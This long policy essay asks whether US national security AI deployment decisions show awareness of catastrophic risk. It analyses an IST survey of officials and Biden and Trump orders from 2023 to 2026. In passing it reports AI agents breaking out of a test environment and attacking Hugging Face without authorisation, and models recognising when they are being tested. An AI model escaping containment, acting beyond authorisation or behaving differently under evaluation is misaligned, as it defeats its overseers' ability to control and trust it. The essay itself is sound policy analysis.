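# Do Governments' AI Deployment Decisions Reflect Awareness of Catastrophic Risk?

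## What counts as evidence that a government is aware of the risk

Governments both warn about advanced artificial intelligence and use it. In November 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, affirming that AI could do "catastrophic" harm, according to *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directing military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced AI models available to their staff "without delay". These acts don't contradict each other, because a government can want a technology it thinks is dangerous. It can also sign a declaration without believing much of it. It is harder to establish whether concern about catastrophe ever changes what a government buys, tests or deploys,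 and doing so requires care about what counts as evidence.

### Catastrophic risk and ordinary faults

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and the more capable ones that people expect to follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose systems as able to do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer, whereas a specialised program does one. A frontier model is one of the most capable systems of the day. Some frontier models work as agents, which take actions themselves with limited human oversight instead of handing a draft to a person.

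Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of essential systems, with human extinction as the extreme case. The threshold is partly a matter of choice. CNAS grades crises by the level of government that has to respond, with local authorities handling an emergency, regional authorities a disaster, and a catastrophe requiring the highest level of national response. California's 2025 law on frontier developers, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, according to the law firm Goodwin's note *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The crash of one airliner would exceed that threshold, so a measure that satisfies California's definition may still fall well short of CNAS's.

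Writers do not agree on a list of the ways AI could cause catastrophic harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents two classifications, one consisting of misalignment, single points of failure and overreliance, and the other of societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Misuse, accident, loss of control and military escalation account for most of the ways a government's own use of AI could cause such harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing book for policymakers, mentions all four.

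Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for example in a cyber or biological attack. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. An accident is an unintended system failure in a setting where failure does great harm. CNAS gives as examples a financial meltdown that begins with AI trading and an exchange of weapons that begins with an error in an AI-enabled command system. Military escalation is the danger that AI speeds up or distorts decisions in a crisis so that states start or expand a war without intending to. *AI in military decision-making* (Garcia 2025) adds that AI could weaken deterrence by making a state less confident that it could strike back after a nuclear attack.

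Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human direction in a way that people cannot promptly correct. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. They found that some experts considered extinction plausible, while others doubted that AI would ever have the necessary abilities. From evidence available before December 2025, they judged that the systems of the time could not cause such a scenario. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes how OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, an AI platform. The harm was far from catastrophic, but the agents had acted on a real company's systems without human authorisation.

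Ordinary faults in AI systems hurt people, and a ministry is right to guard against them, but the damage has limits and someone can usually put it right. Bengio and colleagues' examples of reliability failures include legal briefs that cite nonexistent precedents and an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. But the limits depend on where the system is used. An invented fact that would be a nuisance in a press summary could start a war in an assessment of incoming missiles. Researchers still understand little about how a model's own abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control, so *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on deployment context. This consists of a system's intended use and the environment in which it runs, both of which a government settles when it buys the system.

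### Who makes the decision

A deployment decision is a government's choice to buy, approve, field, limit or withdraw an AI system meant for its own use. Rules for private developers are separate, though they can also show what officials believe.

The decision to deploy AI is seldom one person's. In the United States the president sets the direction, with advice from national security and science staff and, since the autumn of 2026, from a task force on AI. The task force's vice chair, Emil Michael, is also the Pentagon's technology lead, so one of the officials who weigh the dangers of AI works for one of its largest prospective users. In NSPM-11, Trump gave the Pentagon's head 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons. He also told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to revise their procurement so that new models arrive quickly. He gave the job of writing standard test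 methods to the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies. Procurement offices then turn these instructions into contracts.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) are civilian bodies that test frontier models. Trump did not address the memorandum NSPM-11 to the Secretary of Commerce, and it names no task for CAISI, so it gives CAISI no assigned role in the decision to field a frontier model.

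### From what officials know to what they field

Concern about catastrophe changes a deployment decision only if officials learn of a risk, they judge it credible, someone with authority writes it into an order, and the order changes what an agency buys, tests or fields. If any step fails, the decision looks as if nobody had been concerned.

Officials may not learn of a risk in time. CNA reports that OpenAI and other firms disclosed more breakouts by AI agents after the attack on Hugging Face, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The government also has limited means of finding out for itself. CAISI, which the administration has since renamed to include "Super Intelligence", has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to the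 Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials also told the AP that CAISI's staff had now been told to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that findings will be toned down as they are passed up, while others expect the arrangement to give the office more influence. Policymakers may also lack the background to recognise a warning. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, report a gap in knowledge about the consequences of losing control. Their institute had looked for this gap in only two tabletop exercises, which are weak evidence about policymakers in general.

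An official who has heard a warning may still discount it, sometimes reasonably, because evidence about new hazards arrives more slowly than new AI systems do. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. An official's response also depends on what they think AI is. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes people who think it is mostly hype, people who see a powerful but normal technology that institutions will absorb over decades, and people who expect superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than humans. Each will interpret the same incident report differently, and one administration can employ all three. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that Trump told a technology summit in September 2026 that fears about AI were "all a hoax", though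 he allowed that "we have to be careful", and that his own task force met two months later to discuss attacks by autonomous agents. A survey of security practitioners can show how beliefs vary across a profession, but not which beliefs shaped the president's decisions.

A policy document may not record an official's belief about the risk, because the official may have no part in drafting it or the drafters may choose words that colleagues with other views can accept. NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" but does not mention catastrophe. An order can also make its response to a risk voluntary. Three days before he signed NSPM-11, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models, as Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) notes.

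Even a clear order may change little in practice. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, predicts that the policy headings of NSPM-11 will become contract requirements. If a contracting officer copies "controllable" into a clause without a test for it, only the contract's wording changes. An order's effect also depends on funding. Trump called for a test range for national security uses of AI but made it subject to the availability of funds.

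### Four tests of a decision

Outsiders rarely see that whole sequence, but they can ask the same questions about each decision: whether the government named the risk, whether addressing it meant giving up money, time or capability, whether the measure fits a catastrophic hazard or only ordinary unreliability, and whether the decision changes in response to new evidence.

Naming the risk is the easiest kind of evidence to check and the easiest for a government to provide. Its absence is weaker evidence than it seems, because part of the American record is secret and officials may discuss catastrophe at length there. NSPM-11 calls for a classified annex. The White House completed its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

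Commitments that expose a government to a loss are harder to fake than a sentence in a speech about safety, which risks almost nothing. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will lose political support, reputation or money if it fails to follow through. CSET was writing about messages between rivals and allies, but the same reasoning applies to judging what a government believes. A leader can bind herself with a public commitment. She can also spend money at the outset on a testing facility, take on later expenses such as continuing verification, or make investments whose cost she may recover over time, such as in models that are easier to interpret. In a deployment decision, an agency may also accept a delay or go without a capability.

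Expensive measures can still address the wrong hazard. NSPM-11 defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and a department could spend heavily on that while preparing only for minor failures such as bad summaries. A measure against a catastrophic hazard has to work even when the system behaves in ways nobody planned. Strict limits on what an agent can access and a shutdown that does not depend on the agent's cooperation would both qualify. Tests would also qualify if they allow for models recognising that they are being tested, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common.

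A government that refers to "control" of AI may not have catastrophic risk in mind. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which could apply to a rogue agent or a faulty spreadsheet assistant. Trump also ordered that no company should be able to disable a system on which the armed forces depend, but that order concerns control over suppliers and addresses a fear of being cut off. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' summary, a bipartisan Senate bill of September 2025 would count an AI system that operates beyond its intended scope as a loss-of-control scenario, which might include a malfunctioning office tool.

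It is easier to tell whether a decision follows evidence if we know beforehand what evidence would matter. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that policymakers ask the people who propose a policy what evidence would change their minds about a risk, and whether they expect that evidence to arrive while there is still time to act. It also recommends tying indicators, such as how long AI systems can work unaided, to decision points. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues offer a warning scale that runs from level 0, no signs of loss of control, to level 5, a fundamental failure of control. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 means consistent patterns across deployments. If a ministry published what it would do at each level, observers could easily compare its decisions with its plan. Otherwise they have to compare the dates of decisions with the dates of new evidence,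 which can mislead. An official may act after an incident because voters are anxious, and an official who already assumed the worst has no reason to change course when new evidence alarms everyone else.

### Three officials and one approval

Approving an AI system does not by itself show what an official believes about its risks. Suppose three officials, Adams, Baker and Clark, all approve the same AI agent for defending military networks. Each could have a different view of how dangerous it is.

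Adams puts the chance that the deployment leads to a catastrophe at 0.1% and thinks the benefits justify the risk. Baker puts it at 5% but thinks a rival poses a greater risk. She estimates that holding back leaves a 12% chance that the rival causes an equally bad outcome, and that deploying cuts this to 4%. Deploying therefore carries a total risk of about 9%, compared with 12% for holding back, so she approves it. Clark also estimates 5% and would refuse if he could, but his office only certifies that the file is complete.

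| Official | Estimate of catastrophe | Reason for approving | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0.1% | The benefits outweigh so small a risk | Evidence that the risk is far higher |
| Baker | 5% | A rival's lead looks more dangerous | A rival that verifiably slows down |
| Clark | 5% | He has no power to refuse | Authority to stop the deployment |

An outsider sees three identical signatures. Officials sign whether they hold the low estimate or the high one, so a signature doesn't show which estimate a given official holds. Approval is equally likely under either belief, which means the likelihood ratio is 1 and someone who began with even odds still has even odds. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority, but Baker could fully agree and still sign.

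The conditions that officials attach to an approval are stronger evidence of what they believe about the risk. Suppose a safeguard would remove a fifth of the risk and delay the system by a week. It would lower the risk by one percentage point on Baker's estimate of 5%, but by only 0.02 points on Adams's estimate of 0.1%. If Baker's estimate is sincere, she should want the safeguard badly, whether or not there is a rival, whereas Adams might reasonably not bother. An approval that omits safeguards that would cause so little delay is therefore some evidence that the signatory thinks the risk is small or, like Clark, had no power to set terms.

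Caution is as hard to interpret as approval, because agencies also hold back for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. An agency may keep a model away from a database because privacy law forbids the use, and in NSPM-11 Trump rules out unauthorised surveillance and requires respect for the laws that protect Americans' privacy. Lawyers may hold up a purchase over who pays if the system fails. Concerns about liability can also affect conduct whatever anyone thinks about catastrophe. When Trump's task force met in November 2026, its members discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. A six-month delay for any of these reasons looks the same as a six-month delay for fear of losing control of AI. The difference appears when circumstances change, because an official who was waiting for legal clearance will go ahead once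 counsel agrees, whatever the latest news about runaway agents.

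## What US national security officials say they believe

An approval shows little about what the person who signed it believes, so some researchers have asked officials directly. One detailed attempt is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the think tank whose tabletop exercises suggested that policymakers know little about the consequences of losing control of AI. IST questioned 111 people from the American national security world in the spring and summer of 2026. The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Most respondents nonetheless put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050 below 10%.

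### Who answered

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues drafted their questions between January and March 2026, with advice from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about future events. They sent 350 invitations and collected answers from 30 April to 15 July. Most people filled in an online form of more than 70 questions, and the researchers offered $150 to everyone who finished. Sixteen people answered in an interview instead, where they may have felt some pressure to sound responsible, but the researchers doubt that this altered the overall results.

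Of the 111 respondents, 87% serve or have served in government, for a median of ten years, and nearly a quarter of those have served for 20 years or more. They include former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. Among those with government service, 47% had worked at the Pentagon, 36% at the State Department, 33% in the Executive Office of the President and 21% in the intelligence agencies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, says nearly half of all respondents had worked at the Pentagon, but the 47% excludes people who never worked in government, so the share of all respondents is closer to 41%.

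They also knew AI unusually well, which makes their views less representative. About 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% work on AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. The team recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, which produced a convenience sample, made up of people the researchers could reach. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that it probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue and share IST's interest in its risks. A colonel who buys transcription software for a headquarters was unlikely to be invited, yet such purchases are part of what the government deploys.

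The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The same month, before anyone had answered the survey, the funder's national security lead, Hamza Chaudhry, said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) that the work would capture how professionals view "the dangers of advanced AI". But the questionnaire also asked about benefits and let people say that they had no concerns. The funder's campaigning is more likely to have influenced who accepted the invitation and which results the publicity emphasised than to have changed any one person's answers.

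Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that the report's lead author said at the launch event that the survey closed just before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In the report's conclusion, however, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their fieldwork coincided with the most serious AI incidents on record. The company and government disclosures they cite date from 21 July or later, so the answers are best treated as a baseline from before the incidents became widely known.

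### How likely they think disaster is

Respondents worried most about other people misusing AI. When asked to rank the three greatest threats from AI to national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. Security flaws in AI systems and the gradual surrender of human agency to AI tied at 39%.

This ranking does not obviously favour restraint. Fear that the government's own systems will escape control is a better reason to hold back than fear of an enemy's AI-assisted cyberattack. An official who chiefly fears such an attack has a reason to deploy AI for defence sooner. Among respondents, 78% named cybersecurity as one of the functions that could gain most from AI, and 73% named intelligence analysis.

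The respondents disagreed widely about that danger. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but a quarter of them put it at 15% or less and another quarter at 75% or more. The answers clustered towards the two ends. DiMolfetta's headline used a threshold of at least a 10% chance, which 87% of respondents met. That 87% would include both someone who answered 10% and someone who answered 90%, though the two might give opposite advice about the same system.

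The median respondent to the survey in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the probability of loss of control within ten years at 33%. The institute's press release misreported this as 33% of respondents expecting loss of control. If all 111 respondents had answered 33%, the median would be the same, and none of them would expect it to happen. Mauro records that the lead author, at the launch event, described respondents as "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control, although the median respondent thought it twice as likely not to.

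The press release also describes AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", but the report's account of the question does not include that condition. An agent that engineers take a week to shut down would fit the report's description but not the press release's. If respondents had the report's description in mind, a high number would not necessarily mean they were very alarmed.

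The officials' estimates of catastrophe were much lower. When asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, 26% of them gave a probability of at least 10%. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that 40% gave at least 5%. The most common answers were between 1% and 5%. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI in the next 50 years below 1%.

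The two sets of estimates can be consistent. Someone who sees a 33% chance of loss of control by 2036 and a 3% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 must think that at most one loss of control in eleven leads to mass death by 2050. Many respondents may expect AI systems to escape human direction and cause disruption or embarrassment, but expect people to eventually contain them. A government that held this view could tolerate considerable loss of control.

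Respondents gave their catastrophe estimates in bands, so nobody can calculate an average, and an answer in the highest band might mean 25% or 90%. They also gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI arriving. Nineteen people put these dates in an impossible order, such as reaching 90% before 50%. The team reordered two of these forecasts and kept only the 50% date from the other 17. Based on the 50% dates, the median forecast was 2032 for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field and 2038 for AI far beyond human level, although 20 people thought the latter would never come. Respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical.

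How much the recruitment affected the result depends on the views of the 239 people who did not take part. If only one in 20 of them would have given a catastrophe at least a 10% chance, the share among everyone invited would be about 12%, less than half the published 26%. The true figure could also be higher than 26%, because serving officials who are worried may have had reasons to decline. A sample like this cannot show which is more likely.

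Specialists in AI risk gave higher estimates in a study that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland released in June 2026. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), 272 experts from 37 countries judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to lead to a catastrophe if nothing changed. With reasonable and affordable countermeasures, five kinds remained above 10%. Only some of these experts work in government, and the study defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A severe financial crash would meet that definition but not the one IST's respondents used, so the two studies cannot show that officials are less worried than specialists.

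### The 61% at or above their own limit

IST asked how probable an AI catastrophe was, and how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Its most quoted result concerns the second question. The project was inspired by Arthur Compton, the physicist who in 1942 had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and then decide whether to continue.

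Asked how much risk they would accept, 35% of respondents said less than 1%, 26% said 5% or more (including 12% who said 20% or more), and 24% felt too uncertain to name a limit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that 61% put the risk "at or above" their own limit.

Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions. The published percentages imply these numbers:

| Estimated risk compared with own limit | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
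|---|---|---|---|
| In a higher band | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same band | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| In a lower band | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No comparison possible | 55 | – | 50% |

The 61% is therefore about 34 people, or 31% of the sample. Of those who gave both numbers, a minority clearly put the risk above their limit. Another nine gave two answers in the same band, so their risk estimates could be above or below their limits. A respondent who thinks the risk is 1% and would accept 4% counts towards the 61%, because both numbers fall in the band from 1% to just under 5%. So does someone who thinks the risk is one in a million and would accept one in 200, because both are below 1%.

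Tkeshelashvili and colleagues state the denominator correctly in their summary and findings, but not everywhere. They title an appendix chart with the claim that most experts put the risk above their acceptable threshold, but only 45% of the 56 did. In the foreword, Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, refer to a majority of respondents. IST reports the 61% in its press release without mentioning the 55 people that figure leaves out.

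The true share who think the risk is at or above their limit could be as low as 31%, if none of those 55 think so, or as high as 80%, if all of them do. Someone who declines to name a limit may believe that no risk of mass death is acceptable, or may find such numbers meaningless.

Even the 25 people whose risk estimates were clearly above their limit need not oppose any particular deployment, because the question was about what society should accept for AI leadership in general. An official could consider the world's total risk intolerable and still believe that a certain American system reduces it, as Baker did in the example of the three approvals. Still, these 25 experienced people told IST that the danger exceeds what they think society should bear for AI leadership, and most of the sample have worked for a government that is pursuing that leadership.

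### Speed, safety and limits on use

Respondents' views on the pace of AI development were moderate. When asked to weigh speed against safety, 38% chose a balance, 32% favoured safety (12% strongly) and 29% favoured speed (2% strongly). The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 says that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Few respondents seem to share that confidence, though the comparison is loose because IST asked about developing AI and the strategy concerns military adoption.

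The officials were wary of AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous. When asked which of four combinations of autonomy and breadth developers should prioritise, only 10% chose this one, while 28% chose narrow, autonomous AI and another 28% chose general-purpose AI under close supervision. This finding is more useful for deployment decisions than the answers about 2050, because a procurement office can choose how much autonomy to give a system.

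Agreement was strongest on limits for particular uses. Some 96% said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70% would bar AI from starting military action that could escalate into conflict between states. Smaller shares supported bans on autonomous cyber operations (67%) and on machines that kill without human authorisation (56%). Many of those who did not choose the last ban still gave high odds of losing control of AI, so we cannot infer from an official's general concern about AI which systems they would refuse to field.

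Respondents had the most faith in testing and evaluation to prevent catastrophe and the least in international coordination. The share who rated testing as effective is 74% in the detailed findings but 79% in the summary box for the same chapter. For technical safeguards such as built-in limits, the figures are 69% and 74%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not explain these gaps, which would disappear if 6% or 7% of respondents had answered "unsure" and the box left them out.

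It also looks odd that more than a third of respondents were "extremely concerned" about the lack of international norms for military AI, while none chose that answer for any other diplomatic risk on the list. Such a sharp difference may come from a fault in the survey form or the data. These oddities don't change the ranking of the answers, but they are a reason not to rely on differences of a few percentage points.

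Some of the most striking percentages come from small groups. Only 42 people, mostly cybersecurity specialists, answered a question about whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its scope in cyberspace. About half said it depended on how the system was built, 26% (about 11 people) were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and none were highly confident. The report's discussion of key findings presents these figures alongside full-sample results without mentioning that they come from a smaller group.

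Only 25 respondents were asked about biological and chemical weapons. A third of them thought AI already meaningfully raises the risk of bioweapons, and another 37% thought it would within two or three years, for a total of 70%. According to Mauro, Melissa Hopkins, one of the project's advisers, said at the launch event that all 70% believed the risk had already risen. Like the remark about loss of control, her claim was more alarming than the data.

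### What they wrote in their own words

Many respondents used the open questions to criticise the government they had worked for. Their most common complaint was that the national security community has not grasped how fast AI is improving. One wrote that "we are fighting the war of 2023 still", and others described colleagues who were only now starting conversations that specialists had years ago. Answers to the closed questions support this complaint, with 59% naming speed of response among the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats and 48% naming legal frameworks.

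Respondents also complained that the government depends on the companies it buys from. They described senior officials with little technical knowledge and agencies that cannot independently measure what a frontier model can do. Cybersecurity Dive treated the inability to verify companies' claims as a key finding of the survey.

Dependence on vendors could distort officials' beliefs about AI risk. To win a contract, a supplier can play down a model's faults or exaggerate its power. One respondent complained that companies promise everything while their models "fail drastically" in national security settings. An official who relies on such accounts could worry too much about superintelligence and too little about a model producing a mistaken target list.

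Some people also said that nobody would know how to respond to a warning sign. One expected warning signs before a disaster but doubted that institutions would be ready for them. Another said there were almost no legal frameworks or guidelines, and a third predicted that safety would keep taking "a back seat" to rapid deployment. If they are right, even an official who notices a warning and believes it has no procedure for ordering a response. Others feared that staff would gradually hand tasks to AI until their own skills faded and no one remembered which safeguards the AI had replaced.

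It is unclear how many people held these views because the team seldom reports counts. They used large language models to pick out themes in more than 1,000 open-ended answers, then read the full text to check them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in their discussion that respondents "were clear" that no mechanism exists for acting on a warning of lost control. In the detailed findings, they attribute the worries about losing control to "a smaller but insistent group" and say the missing framework came up about as often. The detailed findings are more cautious and probably closer to what people wrote.

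A minority disagreed with the survey's premises. One respondent thought that leaders had "focused too much on the risk" and so held back innovation. Several rejected artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, as a basis for policy. One of them argued that the armed forces can improve their capabilities whatever anyone believes about AGI, and others accused companies of bending the definition to attract investors. One of these sceptics still thought that people were vastly overestimating the gains from current AI and vastly underestimating the risks.

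In roughly a quarter of the answers about obstacles to military adoption, respondents blamed slow procurement. Some blamed a culture with almost no tolerance for failed programmes, or one that "confuses caution with control". These respondents describe agencies that hesitate because a failed project damages careers, which is another reason for caution unrelated to catastrophic risk.

### Earlier interviews and public statements

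The complaint about missing plans predates the current generation of AI. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews from late 2019 to the end of 2020 with 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and others came from civil society and business. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and covered dangers over the next 50 to 100 years.

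The interviewees widely thought existing policy was inadequate. A UN health security official said in early 2020 that it would be "too late" to prepare if a pandemic struck the next day. An author of AI policy was unsure what the response would be if AI suddenly developed powerful and harmful abilities. Several thought governments would act only after a disaster of some size. Nathan and Hyams also found their participants through trusted contacts and referrals, and not all of them worked on catastrophic threats, so the 16 interviews cannot show what policymakers in general believed. But people in different institutions, working on different technologies, described the same weakness that some of IST's respondents described in 2026.

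Nathan and Hyams ask whether such failures come from particular arrangements, which a government could reform, or from features of politics itself, such as incentives to think only as far as the next election. They cite research on climate policy which found that well-meaning senior officials struggled to achieve much change while keeping their positions. Clark, who would have refused the AI agent if he could, had a milder form of this problem. Even an official with the formal power to refuse may expect to lose influence, or the job, by refusing.

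Public statements are easier to collect than interviews, but they are weaker evidence of belief because speakers risk little by making them. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects statements from policymakers and experts in both countries and concludes that leading figures in each have acknowledged extreme risks. Representative Beyer, for example, argued that Congress could not ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction. Four senators, Romney, Reed, Moran and King, warned that terrorists or foreign adversaries could use frontier AI to cause catastrophic harm. Most of the Chinese examples on safety came from scientists and a national standards committee.

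Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risk, so their method could hardly have produced a different conclusion, and they don't claim to have searched systematically. Their collection shows that the idea had reached Congress by 2024, but not whether most members took it seriously. The American examples about safety come from legislators and from experts testifying to them. None come from the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, where officials decide which military systems to field.

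Later collections of statements have the same bias. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, compiled by campaigners promoting the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains remarks that politicians of both parties made in the summer of 2025. One politician called superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats" facing the country. Another was more guarded, noting that experts disagree about whether human-level AI is years or decades away.

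### The people now in charge

IST's survey comes closer than these studies to the people who buy and approve AI, but it cannot isolate their views. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues pool current and former officials and publish no separate results for either group. According to Mauro, co-author Bridget Williams told the launch event that "many" respondents were still serving but gave no number. The senior appointed officials described in the paper are former officials, and the generals are retired.

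Current and former officials could well answer differently, and pooling their answers hides any such difference. Someone who left government years ago can express alarm without contradicting a superior, while a current appointee works for a president who has called fears about AI a hoax. Confidentiality reduces that pressure but may not remove it. The two groups also differ in what they know, because a serving official may have seen classified tests that make AI look more or less dangerous.

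The survey also had no questions about whether respondents had approved, delayed or refused a system, or whether they had the authority to do so. A respondent who gave a 75% chance of lost control might run a procurement office or might have no influence on deployment. Since 85% of the sample work on AI's risks and opportunities, advisers may outnumber the officials who sign contracts.

The survey used a convenience sample, so it can show that some people hold a view but not how many do. If everyone answered the question about a catastrophe killing 10 million people, about 29 respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. Most of the sample have worked in the agencies that would have to respond, so the belief exists among people with long experience of government. This makes it hard to explain rapid deployment by claiming that nobody in those circles has considered the danger. The survey doesn't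 show whether the few people who set policy in 2026 share the belief, or whether those who do share it are listened to.

A second round would help with one of the four tests, whether views and decisions follow new evidence. In the press release from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the lead author said she was sure the summer's incidents would have influenced the results. If IST asked the same people the same questions again and counted serving officials separately, it could find out whether the estimates had risen and among whom.

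## What US presidents have ordered, from 2023 to 2026

Presidents Biden and Trump both told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Biden named catastrophic risks, though mostly in rules about the models that companies build. In 2024 he also banned certain uses of AI and told agencies to test risky systems or not use them. Trump rescinded those rules in June 2026. He now requires that AI systems be controllable and that agencies test them, but the public text doesn't require systems to pass those tests before agencies field them.

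### Order 14110 and the most capable models

Biden signed executive order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. It contains the plainest description of catastrophic capabilities in any of these texts. The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly trained model that excels, or could easily be modified to excel, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such a model might make it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The last of these is a case of loss of control, although the definition does not use the phrase.

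Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require companies developing models that met this definition to report their training plans, their protections against model theft, and their safety test results. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Until official testing guidance existed, companies also had to report any test results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, and whether a model could copy and spread itself.

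The reporting duty did not affect which AI systems an agency could deploy. The Office of Management and Budget wrote separate rules for civilian agencies, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which set minimum practices for AI that affects the public's rights and safety. Biden gave his staff 270 days to propose a memorandum covering the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

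In the meantime, he ordered the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security each to complete a pilot project within 180 days, deploying AI such as large language models to find and help repair weaknesses in government networks. The same order named automated cyberattack as a danger. These positions are consistent if the main fear is an enemy's AI, as it was in the 2026 survey.

### The 2024 memorandum and its bans

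On 24 October 2024, Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. In it, he warned that the country could lose ground to its competitors unless it used AI with "responsible speed". He also asked the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, to test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests, which required the companies' consent, would cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and a model's ability to carry out malicious acts autonomously or automate the building of other dangerous models. The Department of Energy would test for nuclear and radiological dangers, and both bodies had to report to the president at least once a year.

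The results were not formally tied to what agencies bought. NSM-25 makes each agency, rather than the institute, responsible for evaluating the AI systems it is considering for national security use. CAISI therefore already lacked a role in fielding decisions before NSPM-11.

Biden also listed different risks for the government's own use of AI. He told agencies to watch for nine kinds, including danger to life and property, harm to privacy, discrimination, operators who do not understand the system, leaks of classified data, poor performance and sabotage by foreign states. Danger to life could in principle include a catastrophe, but loss of control and biological weapons are not on the list. Both concerns had shaped the tests for companies' models a few pages earlier.

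A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), turned these concerns into rules. It banned nine uses of AI, and most of the bans protect civil rights. One, for example, forbade agencies to track people solely because they exercised free speech. The only ban that clearly concerns a catastrophe forbade agencies to remove a human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, but only after rigorous testing and with trained staff overseeing the estimates.

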